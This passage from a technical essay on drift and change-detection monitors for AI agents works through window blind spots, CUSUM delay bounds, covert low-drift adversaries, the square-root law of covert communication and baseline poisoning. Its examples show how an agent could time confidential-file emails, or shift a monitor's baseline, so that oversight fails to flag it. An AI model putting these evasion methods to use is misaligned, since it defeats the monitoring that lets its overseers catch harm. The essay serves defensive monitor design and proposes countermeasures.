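for every event $S$ and every pair of windows $(W_1,W_2)$ that it compares, where $|W|$ is the length of a window. In words, every event must be equally common, on average, in both windows of every pair.

A perfect distance is zero only if both windows give every event the same probability, and an event's probability in a window is the average of $f$ over that window. Conversely, if $f$ varies over time but satisfies the condition, then for any two behaviors $P$ and $Q$, a system that follows $P$ with probability $f(t)$ and $Q$ otherwise keeps changing but never raises an alarm. The condition depends only on the windows, so $P$ can be harmless and $Q$ catastrophic, and a better distance measure would not detect the change.

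### Three kinds of reference window

Suppose first that both windows have length $l$ and slide together. If their averages are always equal, both averages must change at the same rate as the windows move, which gives

$$f(t+l)-f(t)=f(t)-f(t-l).$$

$f$ therefore changes by the same amount from each window to the next. A probability cannot rise or fall forever, so that amount must be zero. The detector misses exactly those changes that repeat with a period equal to the window's length.

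This argument holds only for an endless stream, and over a short stretch more changes can go undetected. Suppose each window holds 100 records and a behavior starts at a steady rate of 10%. Then, in each new block of 100, the rate is one percentage point higher in the first half and one point lower in the second half than in the same halves of the previous block. After ten of these steps, the rate is 20% in the first half and 0% in the second, yet adjacent windows have had equal expected averages throughout.

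If the reference is fixed, changes cancel out only if the sliding window's average stays constant, so whatever enters the window must match what leaves it. The detector again misses behavior that repeats every window length, but only if its average equals the reference's. Behavior inside the reference can vary in any way.

A growing reference contains all the records before the current window. If its average always matches the window's, adding a whole window to the reference leaves the reference average unchanged, so that average must repeat with period $l$. But as the reference grows, one window can move its average less and less, so the repeating average must be constant. The detector therefore misses no variation after the initial period. It can still miss variation within the initial period if the behavior then settles at that period's average.

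These results assume that the monitor updates after every record. If it updates only after a full batch, it can miss any change that begins and ends within that batch.

### Ten records in every hundred

Suppose an agent emails a confidential file in each of the first ten of every 100 records and never in the other 90. Its rate switches between 100% and 0%, but any 100 consecutive records contain exactly ten such emails. For several window lengths, the table shows the two adjacent windows that differ most. The last column divides their difference by the standard deviation that difference would have if each record independently had a 10% chance of containing the email.

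| Records per window | Emails in the two windows | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 and 0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| 101 | 11 and 10 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 20 and 10 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 20 and 20 | 0 |

Doubling the window from 100 to 200 does not help, because a pattern that repeats every 100 records also repeats every 200.

A fixed reference of 100 records would reveal the bursts if it contained no such emails, since counts of zero and ten differ by about 3.2 standard errors. But if the agent used to send these emails at random and the reference happened to contain ten, the monitor would never register the switch to bursts. Two sliding windows could detect the switch only briefly, before both contained only bursts, and the expected difference would be at most about two standard deviations.

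Comparing each window with the growing reference can detect the bursts in theory, but the difference shrinks as the reference grows. After 110 records, the reference contains 20 emails, a rate of 18.2%, against 10% in the next window, which is a difference of about two standard errors. After 1,010 records, the reference rate is 10.9% and the difference is 0.3 standard errors.

Another clue to the bursts is that the counts are too regular. If each record independently had a 10% chance of containing the email, a window of 100 would contain exactly ten only 13% of the time. Ten separate windows in a row would each contain exactly ten about once in 600 million tries. Drift monitors usually test for differences that are too large, so they don't flag counts that are too regular.

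### Streams built to escape detection

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with 500 runs of each setup. The records were points drawn from two overlapping squares, and the change rotated this pattern by 90 degrees. The sliding windows held 100 records. For each pair of windows, they ran a permutation test, computing the MMD and then shuffling the records between the windows 2,500 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produced an MMD at least as large as the original.

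The table gives the smallest p-value in the stream, as a range covering the middle 80% of runs. A value of 0.00 means the detector found the change.

| Stream | Fixed reference of 100 | Fixed reference of 150 | Growing reference, from 100 | Two sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats throughout | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Varies for 100 records, then stays constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
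| Varies for 100 records, then repeats | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed reference of 150 records detects the first stream because one and a half cycles have a different average from one cycle. Hinder and colleagues report that the results matched their predictions with one exception, apparently a growing reference that started at 150 records. With that reference, the p-value should have been zero but reached 0.02 or more in a tenth of the runs on one stream. A p-value of 0.02 would still count as a detection at the 5% level.

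The high p-values are also suspicious. In a stream that never changed, five separate comparisons would all give p-values above 0.27 only about 21% of the time. In the repeating stream, every comparison of the two sliding windows gave a p-value of about 0.27 or higher in 90% of runs. The repeating stream therefore looked steadier than one that never changed, as the bursts of emails did.

### Weekends and leaks in a water network

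A monitor's designer can also use a blind spot deliberately to ignore expected changes. Water pressure in a city's pipes follows daily and weekly cycles, which can hide a leak. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, simulated a water network modeled on parts of the old town of Limassol, Cyprus. They generated 364 days of readings from 29 pressure sensors at 15-minute intervals and added one leak, 7 to 19 millimeters across, to each simulation.

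They then used MMD to compare two adjacent sliding windows of various lengths. One-day windows flagged the weekends. Two-week windows responded more strongly to the seasons than to the leak. One-week windows mainly flagged the leak, since every window contained the same days of the week. At six and a half days, the results swung up and down because the two windows no longer contained equal shares of the weekend. A statistics textbook from Macmillan similarly recommends averaging over one full season to remove the seasonal pattern when forecasting.

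Vaquet and colleagues also tried subtracting a typical week from the readings, but one-week windows worked better and did not require a leak-free history. With one-week windows, the best method was to train a classifier to tell the two windows apart, which it can do only if they differ. It detected even the 7-millimeter leaks, after about five days.

Comparing each week with the one before also risks missing behavior that repeats weekly. If someone began drawing water illegally every Saturday, the first theft would make that week differ from the previous one. After that, every week would contain one theft, so the comparison would no longer reveal the thefts.

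### Blind to the metric or blind to the window

Hinder and colleagues distinguish these window blind spots from metric blind spots, in which the chosen statistic misses a real difference between the windows. For example, feature-by-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests miss changes that affect only the correlations between features. In an earlier survey, Hinder and colleagues tried these tests on two artificial datasets with such changes. The tests did little better than chance, as did a classifier that could draw only straight boundaries. More flexible classifiers did better.

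Monitoring a model's errors can also miss changes. Vaquet and colleagues trained models to predict the next pressure reading and treated large errors as a sign of a leak. The models predicted almost as well with a small leak as without one, so this method detected small leaks no better than chance.

A model that adapts to new data can hide even a large change from an error monitor. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) found this effect when monitors that accumulate errors over time tracked adaptive random forests, which replace parts of themselves when their accuracy drops. A forest that does not adapt avoids this problem but was up to about 24 percentage points less accurate after a complete shift. Comparing distributions between windows restored detection on one set of artificial streams, but it repeatedly raised false alarms on streams where the model already made some errors before the drift.

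Some metric blind spots are deliberate. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, argue that a distance sensitive to every possible difference is impractical. For example, two distributions could differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. For data with infinitely many possible values, such as real numbers, detecting even a large difference of this general kind can take arbitrarily many records. They propose choosing a family $\mathcal A$ of events that matter to the user and measuring

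$$d_{\mathcal A}(P,Q)=2\sup_{A\in\mathcal A}|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

If the family of chosen events is not too complex, the number of records needed depends on the size of the change to be detected, not on how many values the data can take. The tradeoff is that the detector misses any change that leaves the probabilities of those events the same.

The two kinds of missed change need different fixes. If an agent starts to open confidential files and email outsiders in the same sessions, a statistic that counts sessions containing both actions will detect this without any change to the windows. If the agent misbehaves every Saturday, no statistic that compares one whole week with another will detect it, so the monitor needs different windows.

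### Closing the gaps

A team can run several comparisons at once with different window lengths. The monitor then misses a change only if it cancels out in every comparison, so adding a comparison can only reduce what the monitor misses. How much it helps depends on the lengths. A pattern that repeats every 50 records cancels out in windows of both 100 and 150 records. Windows of 100 and 101 records have no common divisor greater than 1, so over an endless stream no repeating pattern cancels out in both, but the 101-record windows reveal the bursts of emails by only 0.2 standard deviations. Windows of 100 and 63 records also have no common divisor greater than 1, and the 63-record windows reveal the bursts by about three standard deviations.

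Kifer and colleagues also run several pairs of windows in parallel because short windows detect large, sudden changes and long ones detect smaller changes that last. Each pair has its own threshold. Kifer and colleagues keep the baseline window fixed until the detector reports a change, so the monitor can always compare new behavior with the original. The window theorem shows that a monitor with this baseline can still miss repeating behavior whose average matches the baseline's.

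An ideal detector that combined a growing reference with two sliding windows would miss no changes. The growing reference can miss a change only if behavior is constant after the initial period, and the sliding windows can miss it only if behavior repeats from the start. Behavior that meets both conditions never changes. In the experiment, at least one of the two schemes detected each stream.

A third remedy avoids splitting the records into two windows. If the distribution never changes, knowing when a record arrived tells an observer nothing about its content. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) uses this fact to test for any change within a single block of records. It gives each record a timestamp and tests whether time and content are statistically independent. The test uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which looks for a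 function $u$ of the time $T$ and a function $g$ of the content $X$ that vary together:

$$\sup_{u,g}\ \mathrm{Cov}\big(u(T),g(X)\big).$$

Comparing two halves of a block checks the data against only one function of time, which is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The independence test also checks functions that rise and fall repeatedly, so it can detect bursts that are equally common in both halves. Hinder and colleagues state that block tests have no window blind spots.

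However, block tests usually need more data to reach the same certainty, and rapid alternation is still hard to distinguish from no change. Block tests also detect cycles that a team would rather ignore. In the water network, the block test scored lower than the two-window methods because it responded to the weekly cycle as well as to leaks.

### Guarantees and exact timing

In the published version of their survey, Hinder and colleagues call a detector "surely drift-detecting" if, for every possible stream, its chance of giving the right answer approaches 100% as data accumulate. A two-window detector with a window blind spot fails this standard because more data will not reveal a change that cancels out. Even for a detector that meets the standard, no fixed number of records is enough for every stream. One stream may need 100 records and another more than 10,000. Kifer and colleagues similarly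 show that when two samples are compared, whatever their size, some pair of different distributions will probably look the same.

The survey treats cancellation as less of a problem than the later theorem suggests. In its example, a system behaves normally, then abnormally, then normally again. If the split falls in the middle of the abnormal period, both windows have the same average. The survey cites earlier work showing that the chance of choosing such a split is essentially zero, and notes that overlapping windows make the problem less likely. This reasoning applies to a change that happens once, but if behavior repeats with a period equal to the window's length, the two sliding windows have the same average at every position.

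Hinder and colleagues caution that these blind spots might be numerically unstable, so small deviations from the exact pattern could expose the change, but they leave the question to future work. The deviation needed to expose the change depends on the amount of data. If the bursts of ten emails came every 110 records instead of every 100, some adjacent windows of 100 records would contain zero and ten of these emails, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. If they came every 105 records, the largest difference would be between five and ten, or 1.2 standard deviations, which a monitor could easily mistake for noise. An ideal detector with unlimited data would detect both patterns, but with only 100 records per window, the bursts will often go undetected even if the agent's timing is off by 5%.

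## Changes kept too small for the alarm

A monitor that compares two windows discards its earlier evidence whenever the windows move. Sequential detection carries evidence forward from record to record, so even a slight shift will set off the alarm if it lasts long enough. More data always helps detect such a shift, but it doesn't always help with patterns that cancel out between windows. An adversary can still keep the shift so slight that the alarm takes almost as long to go off as it would with no shift at all, and the harm adds up in the meantime.

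### The cumulative sum

The standard sequential detector is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It requires two distributions, $f_0$ for records before the change and $f_1$ for records after it. Each record $x$ gets a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

which is positive if the record is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. The procedure adds these ratios up, restarts at zero whenever the total turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$:

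$$W_n=\max\big(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\big),\qquad W_0=0.$$

Suppose a filter normally flags 2% of an agent's records, and the monitor is meant to detect a rise to 4%. Each flagged record adds 0.69 to the total, and each unflagged one subtracts 0.021. While the rate stays at 2%, the total tends to fall by about 0.006 per record, and the monitor keeps resetting it to zero. At 4%, the total climbs by about 0.008 per record. Without the resets, 10,000 ordinary records would take the total to about −63, and it would then take about 8,000 records at the 4% rate to bring it back to zero.

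A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at measurement 500, too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 measurements after the change, which was lucky, since the average delay at that threshold is over 200. A threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at measurement 112, before the change.

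### Lorden's bound

The false alarm interval, $\gamma$, is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average time from a change to the alarm. How short the delay can be for a given $\gamma$ depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change an average record supplies:

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

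This is the average of $\ell(x)$ after the change. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example it is about 0.0079, the rate at which the CUSUM total climbs once 4% of records carry a flag.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that for a fixed change, the shortest possible delay grows as

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

when $\gamma$ is large. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, sets out the result. The delay here is the worst case over everything that might have happened before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change arrives. The total then has to climb to a threshold of roughly $\ln\gamma$, gaining $D$ per record on average. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this delay for large $\gamma$, and later work proved that essentially the same procedure is optimal for every $\gamma$.

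Because of the logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. With one false alarm per million records, the formula gives a delay of about 1,700 records in detecting the rise from 2% to 4%. With one per 100 million, the delay is about 2,300 records, or a third longer.

Real detectors can take much longer than the bound, because their designers rarely know the right log-likelihood ratio. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) used 33 features of each token to detect where a language model's answer begins to include made-up claims, and estimated the divergence at 3.5. With a false alarm interval of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of $\ln(100)/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the misses included, the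 delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin proves that a CUSUM built on an imperfect score has a longer delay, by a factor of $D$ divided by the evidence per record that the score captures. The learned score captured only 1/4.5 of the available evidence. A drift monitor that feeds a running total with reply lengths or similarity scores is slowed in the same way. The 1.3-token minimum is rough, because the estimate of 3.5 treats the features as independent and normally distributed. A CUSUM built on that assumption took 41 tokens. A false alarm every 100 tokens is also very frequent when the average answer is about 120 tokens long.

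### A change chosen with the alarm in view

Lorden's formula applies when the size of the change stays fixed as $\gamma$ grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) lets an adversary choose the size of the change based on $\gamma$. The monitor watches a quantity that follows Brownian motion, the random path traced by a sum of many tiny independent shocks. Over $t$ time units, ordinary variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt t$. The adversary adds a steady drift of $\mu$ per time unit, or $\mu t$ in total.

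For this process, CUSUM has exact formulas:

$$\gamma=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\big(e^{h}-h-1\big),\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\big(e^{-h}+h-1\big).$$

When $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ and the drift is 1, the formula for $\gamma$ gives $e^h-h-1=500{,}000$, so the threshold is about 13.1 and the delay is about 24 time units. With the same $\gamma$ and a drift of 0.001, the formula gives $e^h-h-1=0.5$, so the threshold is only 0.86 and the delay is about 564,000 units. The last column of the table multiplies the drift by the delay to get the total effect before the alarm, which Ramtin and colleagues call damage.

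| Drift $\mu$ | Threshold $h$ | Average delay | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 61,000 | 605 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 937,000 | 94 |

A drift a thousand times smaller has over twenty times the total effect before the alarm, because it lasts over twenty thousand times as long. With a drift of 0.0001, the alarm comes barely sooner than a false alarm would, but a drift that small has little effect.

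Lorden's formula gives a nonsensical answer for the small drifts. Here $D=\mu^2/2$, so at a drift of 0.001 the formula predicts a delay of nearly 28 million time units, although the monitor raises an alarm every million units even when nothing has changed. Ramtin and colleagues derive the correct behavior for large $\gamma$:

- If $\gamma\mu^2$ grows without limit, the delay is about $\frac{2}{\mu^2}\ln(\gamma\mu^2)$, much shorter than $\gamma$.
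- If $\gamma\mu^2$ settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed share of $\gamma$. At $\mu=1/\sqrt\gamma$ the share is 56%.
- If $\gamma\mu^2$ shrinks to zero, the delay approaches $\gamma$ itself, and the alarm carries almost no information.

An adversary is called covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$, the average time between false alarms. The adversary's total effect is largest when the drift is of order $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and it is then of order $\sqrt\gamma$. This is because the monitor has to distinguish the drift from ordinary variation before its next false alarm is due. Over $\gamma$ time units, ordinary variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt\gamma$, and a drift of $1/\sqrt\gamma$ adds up to the same amount.

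The exact formulas also give a largest total effect of about $0.77\sqrt\gamma$ for any $\gamma$, or about 770 for $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$. Without a monitor, a drift of 1 over the same million time units would have a total effect of a million, so the monitor still limits the adversary severely.

### Records that arrive one at a time

Agents produce separate records, and Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extend the analysis from continuous paths to this case in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. This case has no exact formulas because the CUSUM total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. They prove that the overshoot becomes negligible as the change shrinks, provided the distributions before and after the change meet certain conditions. These hold for normal distributions whose mean or variance shifts, for exponential distributions,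 and for quantities that take only finitely many values.

If the product $\gamma D$ is large, the monitor detects the change well before a false alarm is due. If it is around 1 or below, the detection delay is comparable to $\gamma$. The divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so halving the change quarters the evidence in each record.

An ordinary rare fault can be just as hard to detect as a deliberate change, because the mathematics doesn't depend on intent. For example, a fault that appears in one record in 10,000 and raises the flag rate from 2% to 2.01% produces a divergence of about 0.00000026. With one false alarm per million records, $\gamma D$ is about 0.26, and a CUSUM built for exactly this change would take about 650,000 records to raise an alarm. By then the fault would have occurred about 65 times. Adding up evidence over time is therefore still subject to the $1/\varepsilon^2$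 rule that applies to comparisons of two windows.

### The square-root law of covert communication

The same square root limits the length of secret messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who transmits to a receiver over a noisy radio channel while a warden listens. The warden only needs to decide whether the sender is transmitting, not read the message. The warden's test has a false alarm probability $\alpha$ and a miss probability $\beta$, and a test no better than guessing has $\alpha+\beta=1$.

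According to the theorem, the sender can reliably transmit on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits in $n$ uses of the channel while keeping $\alpha+\beta$ above $1-\epsilon$, for any chosen $\epsilon$. If the sender tries to transmit more, then as $n$ grows, either the warden will easily detect the transmission or the message will fail to get through. The sender and receiver must share a secret that the warden lacks, and the sender must know a lower limit on the noise in the warden's receiver.

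The proof again uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the signal has power $P$ and the warden's noise has power $\sigma^2$, each use of the channel gives the warden evidence of about $P^2/4\sigma^4$. Over $n$ uses, the evidence adds up to

$$\frac{nP^2}{4\sigma^4}.$$

To keep this total constant as $n$ grows, the sender has to reduce $P$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. At such low power, the number of bits that get through is proportional to $nP$, and therefore to $\sqrt n$.

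For example, suppose the warden and the receiver have equally noisy equipment and $\alpha+\beta$ must stay above 0.9. In a million uses of the channel, the sender can transmit about 200 bits, or 25 characters of text. With a hundred times as many uses, the sender can transmit only ten times as many bits, so the average number of bits per use falls toward zero as the number of uses grows.

Better information for the warden changes these numbers but not the square root. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the warden everything that is physically obtainable, including the protocol, the timing, and measurements of the channel. The warden uses this to subtract as much of the ordinary public signal as possible and tests what remains. If the remainder has variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the receiver's noise has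 variance $\sigma_B^2$, the largest covert message is about

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_B^2\ln 2}\sqrt{\delta n}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\delta$ is the total evidence that the sender is willing to give the warden.

Halving the variance that the warden cannot explain halves the amount of message that can be hidden. That amount falls to zero only if the warden can explain all the variation. By analogy, a drift monitor works better if it accounts for the mix of customers, the time of day and the kind of task, because doing so reduces the unexplained variation that could hide a small change.

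Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the remainder is normally distributed and that the warden knows its variance. If the warden remains unsure how noisy the channel normally is, the square-root limit may not apply, and the sender may be able to transmit an amount proportional to $n$. Uncertainty about what is normal can therefore hinder a monitor more than noise of a known size.

### When the limit protects and when it doesn't

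A ceiling of order $\sqrt\gamma$ is reassuring when harm is proportional to the statistical shift. Suppose an agent issues refunds, the daily total has a standard deviation of \$1,000, and the monitor raises a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. Someone who uses the agent to steal a steady amount each day would get at most about \$24,000, on average, before the alarm. The company can budget for that loss or halve it by accepting a false alarm about every 250 days.

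Limiting the average number of harmful acts does not prevent harm that takes only one act. If the filter that flags 2% of records also flags every email that sends a confidential file to an outsider, a monitor with a false alarm interval of a million records limits an adversary to about 108 such emails on average. That is a small number statistically, but the first email may do all the damage.

Ramtin and colleagues allow for other relationships between harm and the size of the shift by letting the harm per record grow as $D^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They find that the largest total harm then grows as $\gamma^{1-\rho}$. Harm proportional to the shift in the mean corresponds to $\rho=\tfrac12$, so the total grows as $\sqrt{\gamma}$. If harm barely decreases as the shift shrinks, $\rho$ is close to 0 and the total grows almost in proportion to $\gamma$.

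A drift statistic puts no limit on harm that doesn't change it, because the measured divergence stays at zero. For example, a monitor of refund totals would miss an agent that paid the right amounts to the wrong people.

The model assumes the adversary knows $\gamma$, which is a large advantage. Many real adversaries would have to guess it. But keeping $\gamma$ secret is weak protection, since the table shows total effects above 560 for drifts that differ by a factor of ten. Ramtin and colleagues also cite their earlier work on adversaries who don't know $\gamma$.

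The formulas also favor the monitor, because they assume a CUSUM designed for the exact drift the adversary chose, while a real monitor has to be designed before anyone knows the drift. If a monitor with $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ is built to detect a drift of 1 and the true drift is 0.1, the delay is about 113,000 time units instead of the 1,500 the formulas give. The total effect is then about 11,300, far above the supposed ceiling of 770.

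The analysis also stops at the first alarm and so treats the drift as caught. At a drift of 0.001, alarms come less than twice as often as they would with no adversary. An investigator who has seen several false alarms may reasonably dismiss the next one. The CUSUM total then resets to zero and the drift continues. The ceiling holds only if investigators follow up every alarm and can recognize its cause.

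### Countermeasures

A monitor can look for many sizes of change at once. The generalized likelihood ratio version of CUSUM checks every possible starting time and every size of change in a given range, and uses the combination that best fits the records. *Beyond boundaries* describes Lorden's proof that this method has a delay of $\ln\gamma/D$ for each size in the range when $\gamma$ is large. Xie and colleagues note that it usually can't be updated with a simple running total, so practical versions search only a window of recent records. A related method averages over the possible sizes instead of picking the best one. Both methods avoid most of the extra delay that comes from designing a monitor for the wrong drift, but neither can detect the drift faster than a CUSUM designed for it.

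A more selective filter shortens the detection delay by raising the divergence. If the filter flagged one ordinary record in 10,000 instead of one in 50, detecting a fault that occurs in one record in 10,000 would take about 70,000 records instead of about 650,000. The fault would occur about seven times before the alarm instead of 65.

The success of a random audit depends on how many harmful acts occur, not on how thinly they are spread. If reviewers check a random 1% of records and recognize every harmful act they see, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one of 108 harmful emails, whether the emails arrive in a day or over a year. If there is only one harmful email, their chance of finding it is 1%. When a single act is enough to cause the harm, a rule that blocks it or requires approval beforehand protects better than any running total.

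Changes that come and go need a different test from CUSUM, which is designed for changes that persist. CUSUM's running total tends to fall back toward zero whenever behavior returns to normal. The Shewhart chart, an older tool from industrial quality control, checks only the latest record or batch and raises an alarm if it is sufficiently abnormal. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false alarm rate, this chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. It is much slower than CUSUM to detect small changes that last.

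Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, therefore run three detectors side by side on a simulated power grid with 23 meters, and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does:

- a CUSUM that estimates the type and size of the attack as it goes
- a Shewhart test on the latest measurements
- a chi-squared test that sorts the last 80 values of an error score into five equally likely ranges and checks whether the counts are too uneven.

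The chi-squared test checks for departures from normal operation without assuming anything about the attack, so it can respond to changes smaller than the CUSUM was designed to find. When Kurt and colleagues gave the three detectors nearly equal intervals between false alarms, the Shewhart test was most often the first to detect intermittent attacks, and the chi-squared test was most often the first to detect small, persistent ones.

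Combining the CUSUM with the extra tests reduced the average delay in detecting very small injections of false data from 48 time units to 39, with one false alarm in about 15,000 units. The combination missed considerably fewer intermittent attacks than the CUSUM alone when false alarms had to be rare, but made almost no difference when they could be frequent. The CUSUM alone was slightly faster against larger, steady attacks, because the extra tests add false alarms and the combination requires a higher CUSUM threshold to offset them.

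Running several detectors together adds little delay when a change is easy to detect. If three independent detectors each raise a false alarm once in a million records, together they raise one about every 333,000. To restore the original interval, each detector's average interval between false alarms, $\gamma$, must triple. By Lorden's formula, this lengthens the delay by only $\ln 3/D$, or about 140 records for the rise from 2% to 4%. But for an adversary near the covert limit, tripling $\gamma$ raises the ceiling on total effect by about 70%.

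All of these detectors also need an accurate description of normal behavior. If the monitor learns that description from live traffic, an adversary may be able to corrupt it.

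## Detectors that learn their baseline from the traffic

A monitor with a fixed baseline for normal behavior becomes less accurate as legitimate use changes. *IDSMorph* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious network traffic, notes that new clients, services and request patterns can move legitimate traffic away from what a detector has learned and cause false alarms. Many monitors therefore keep relearning their baseline from recent records, often without anyone checking those records. An adversary who can add records can then shift the baseline, an attack called baseline poisoning. The adversary sends unusual records that the monitor still accepts, and once the monitor has learned from them, it accepts slightly more unusual ones.

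### A center that follows the data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how far an adversary can push one simple detector. The detector treats each record as a point, takes the mean of $n$ ordinary points as its center $c$, and flags any record farther than a radius $r$ from the center. When it accepts a new point $x$, it drops an old one, $x_{\text{old}}$, and updates the center:

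$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-x_{\text{old}}).$$

The version that is easiest to analyze stores only the center and subtracts that instead of an old point:

$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c).$$

Suppose a monitor of this second kind tracks how many megabytes an agent sends out per task. Its center is 100, its radius is 50 and $n$ is 100, so it accepts anything from 50 to 150 megabytes. An adversary wants it to accept a task that sends 200. A task that sends 150, the most the monitor accepts, moves the center to 100.5. The next task can send 150.5, which moves the center to 101. Each task moves the center by $r/n$, or half a megabyte, so after 100 tasks the center is at 150 and the monitor accepts 200 megabytes, without having raised an alarm along the way.

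Kloft and Laskov prove that an adversary's best strategy against this detector is to always choose the accepted point that lies farthest in the desired direction. They assume the adversary knows the detector's center, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it.

The speed of the attack depends on which old point the detector drops. Dropping a random point gives the same progress on average. Dropping the oldest, as a rolling window does, reduces the number of tasks needed in the example to about 70, because each one replaces an ordinary task near 100 megabytes. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one preserves the variety of the rest, but in simulations the center still moved at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than in the simple version.

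### How far the center can move

The displacement $D$ is the distance the center has moved toward the adversary's target, measured in radii. In the table, $i$ is the number of records the adversary has sent, $\nu$ is the adversary's share of all records, and $\alpha$ is the highest false alarm rate the team will tolerate. The last two limits apply to the average displacement.

| Setting | Limit on $D$ | In the example |
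|---|---|---|
| Adversary sends every record, detector keeps them all | $\ln(1+i/n)$ | About 170 tasks to move the center to 150 |
| Adversary sends every record, detector keeps a fixed number | $i/n$ | 100 tasks to move the center to 150 |
| Adversary sends a share $\nu$ | $\dfrac{\nu}{1-\nu}$ | With a 10% share, the center stays below about 105.6 |
| Adversary sends a share $\nu$, and updates stop if false alarms exceed $\alpha$ | $\dfrac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$ | With a 10% share and a 0.5% cap, the center stays below about 105.8 |

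An adversary who sends every record can move the center any distance, because no other records pull it back. Moving it by five radii takes 500 tasks if the detector keeps a fixed number of records and about 14,700 if it keeps them all. But keeping them all also makes the detector adjust more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which are the reason for updating it.

When the adversary sends only a share $\nu$ of the records, each of its records still pushes the center by the same amount, but ordinary records pull the center back toward 100, and they pull harder the farther it has moved. The push and pull balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, which gives the limit in the table. A longer attack does not move the center past that limit, and moving it to 150 would require half of all records. However, the proof assumes that ordinary behavior stays constant, which is when a monitor has the least need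 to update.

The third limit also assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary record. But as the center rises, tasks that send little data fall outside the radius and the detector discards them, which weakens the pull toward 100 and lets the center move faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add the cap on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of ordinary records, it returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops updating. For example, if ordinary tasks are normally distributed with a mean of 100 megabytes and a standard deviation of 15, a cap of 0.5% would stop the attack when the center reached about 111. The team would need some tasks it knew were ordinary to measure the false alarm rate.

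Because of these limits, it matters who supplies the data. One customer among thousands can barely move a shared baseline, but if a monitor keeps a separate baseline for each customer, each one supplies all the data for their own. A team with a shared baseline could cap each account at 1% of the records used for updates, so that no single account could move the center by more than about 0.01 radii, or half a megabyte in the example. Someone with 20 accounts could still supply 20% of the records and move the center by a quarter of a radius.

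Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a security-testing tool. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. It had stored 250 requests, and an adversary with full control of the traffic never had to send more than about 35% of that number.

According to the formula, an adversary with limited control needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. Kloft and Laskov tested this on an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, which failed when the adversary sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. All 20 attacks started close to the boundary, at most 0.18 radii outside it, so more unusual requests would need a larger share. Sending 15% of the traffic to a busy website could be very expensive, but one person might be able to do it in an afternoon on a little-used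 internal tool.

In a test on 500 held-out requests, a false alarm cap of 0.5% also rarely interrupted normal operation. But 0.5% of 500 is only two or three requests, so a team would want a much larger sample before letting such a cap switch off updates.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of a more complex detector, which uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the data vary most. The detector treats the first few directions as normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them. Each week, it relearns the directions from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged.

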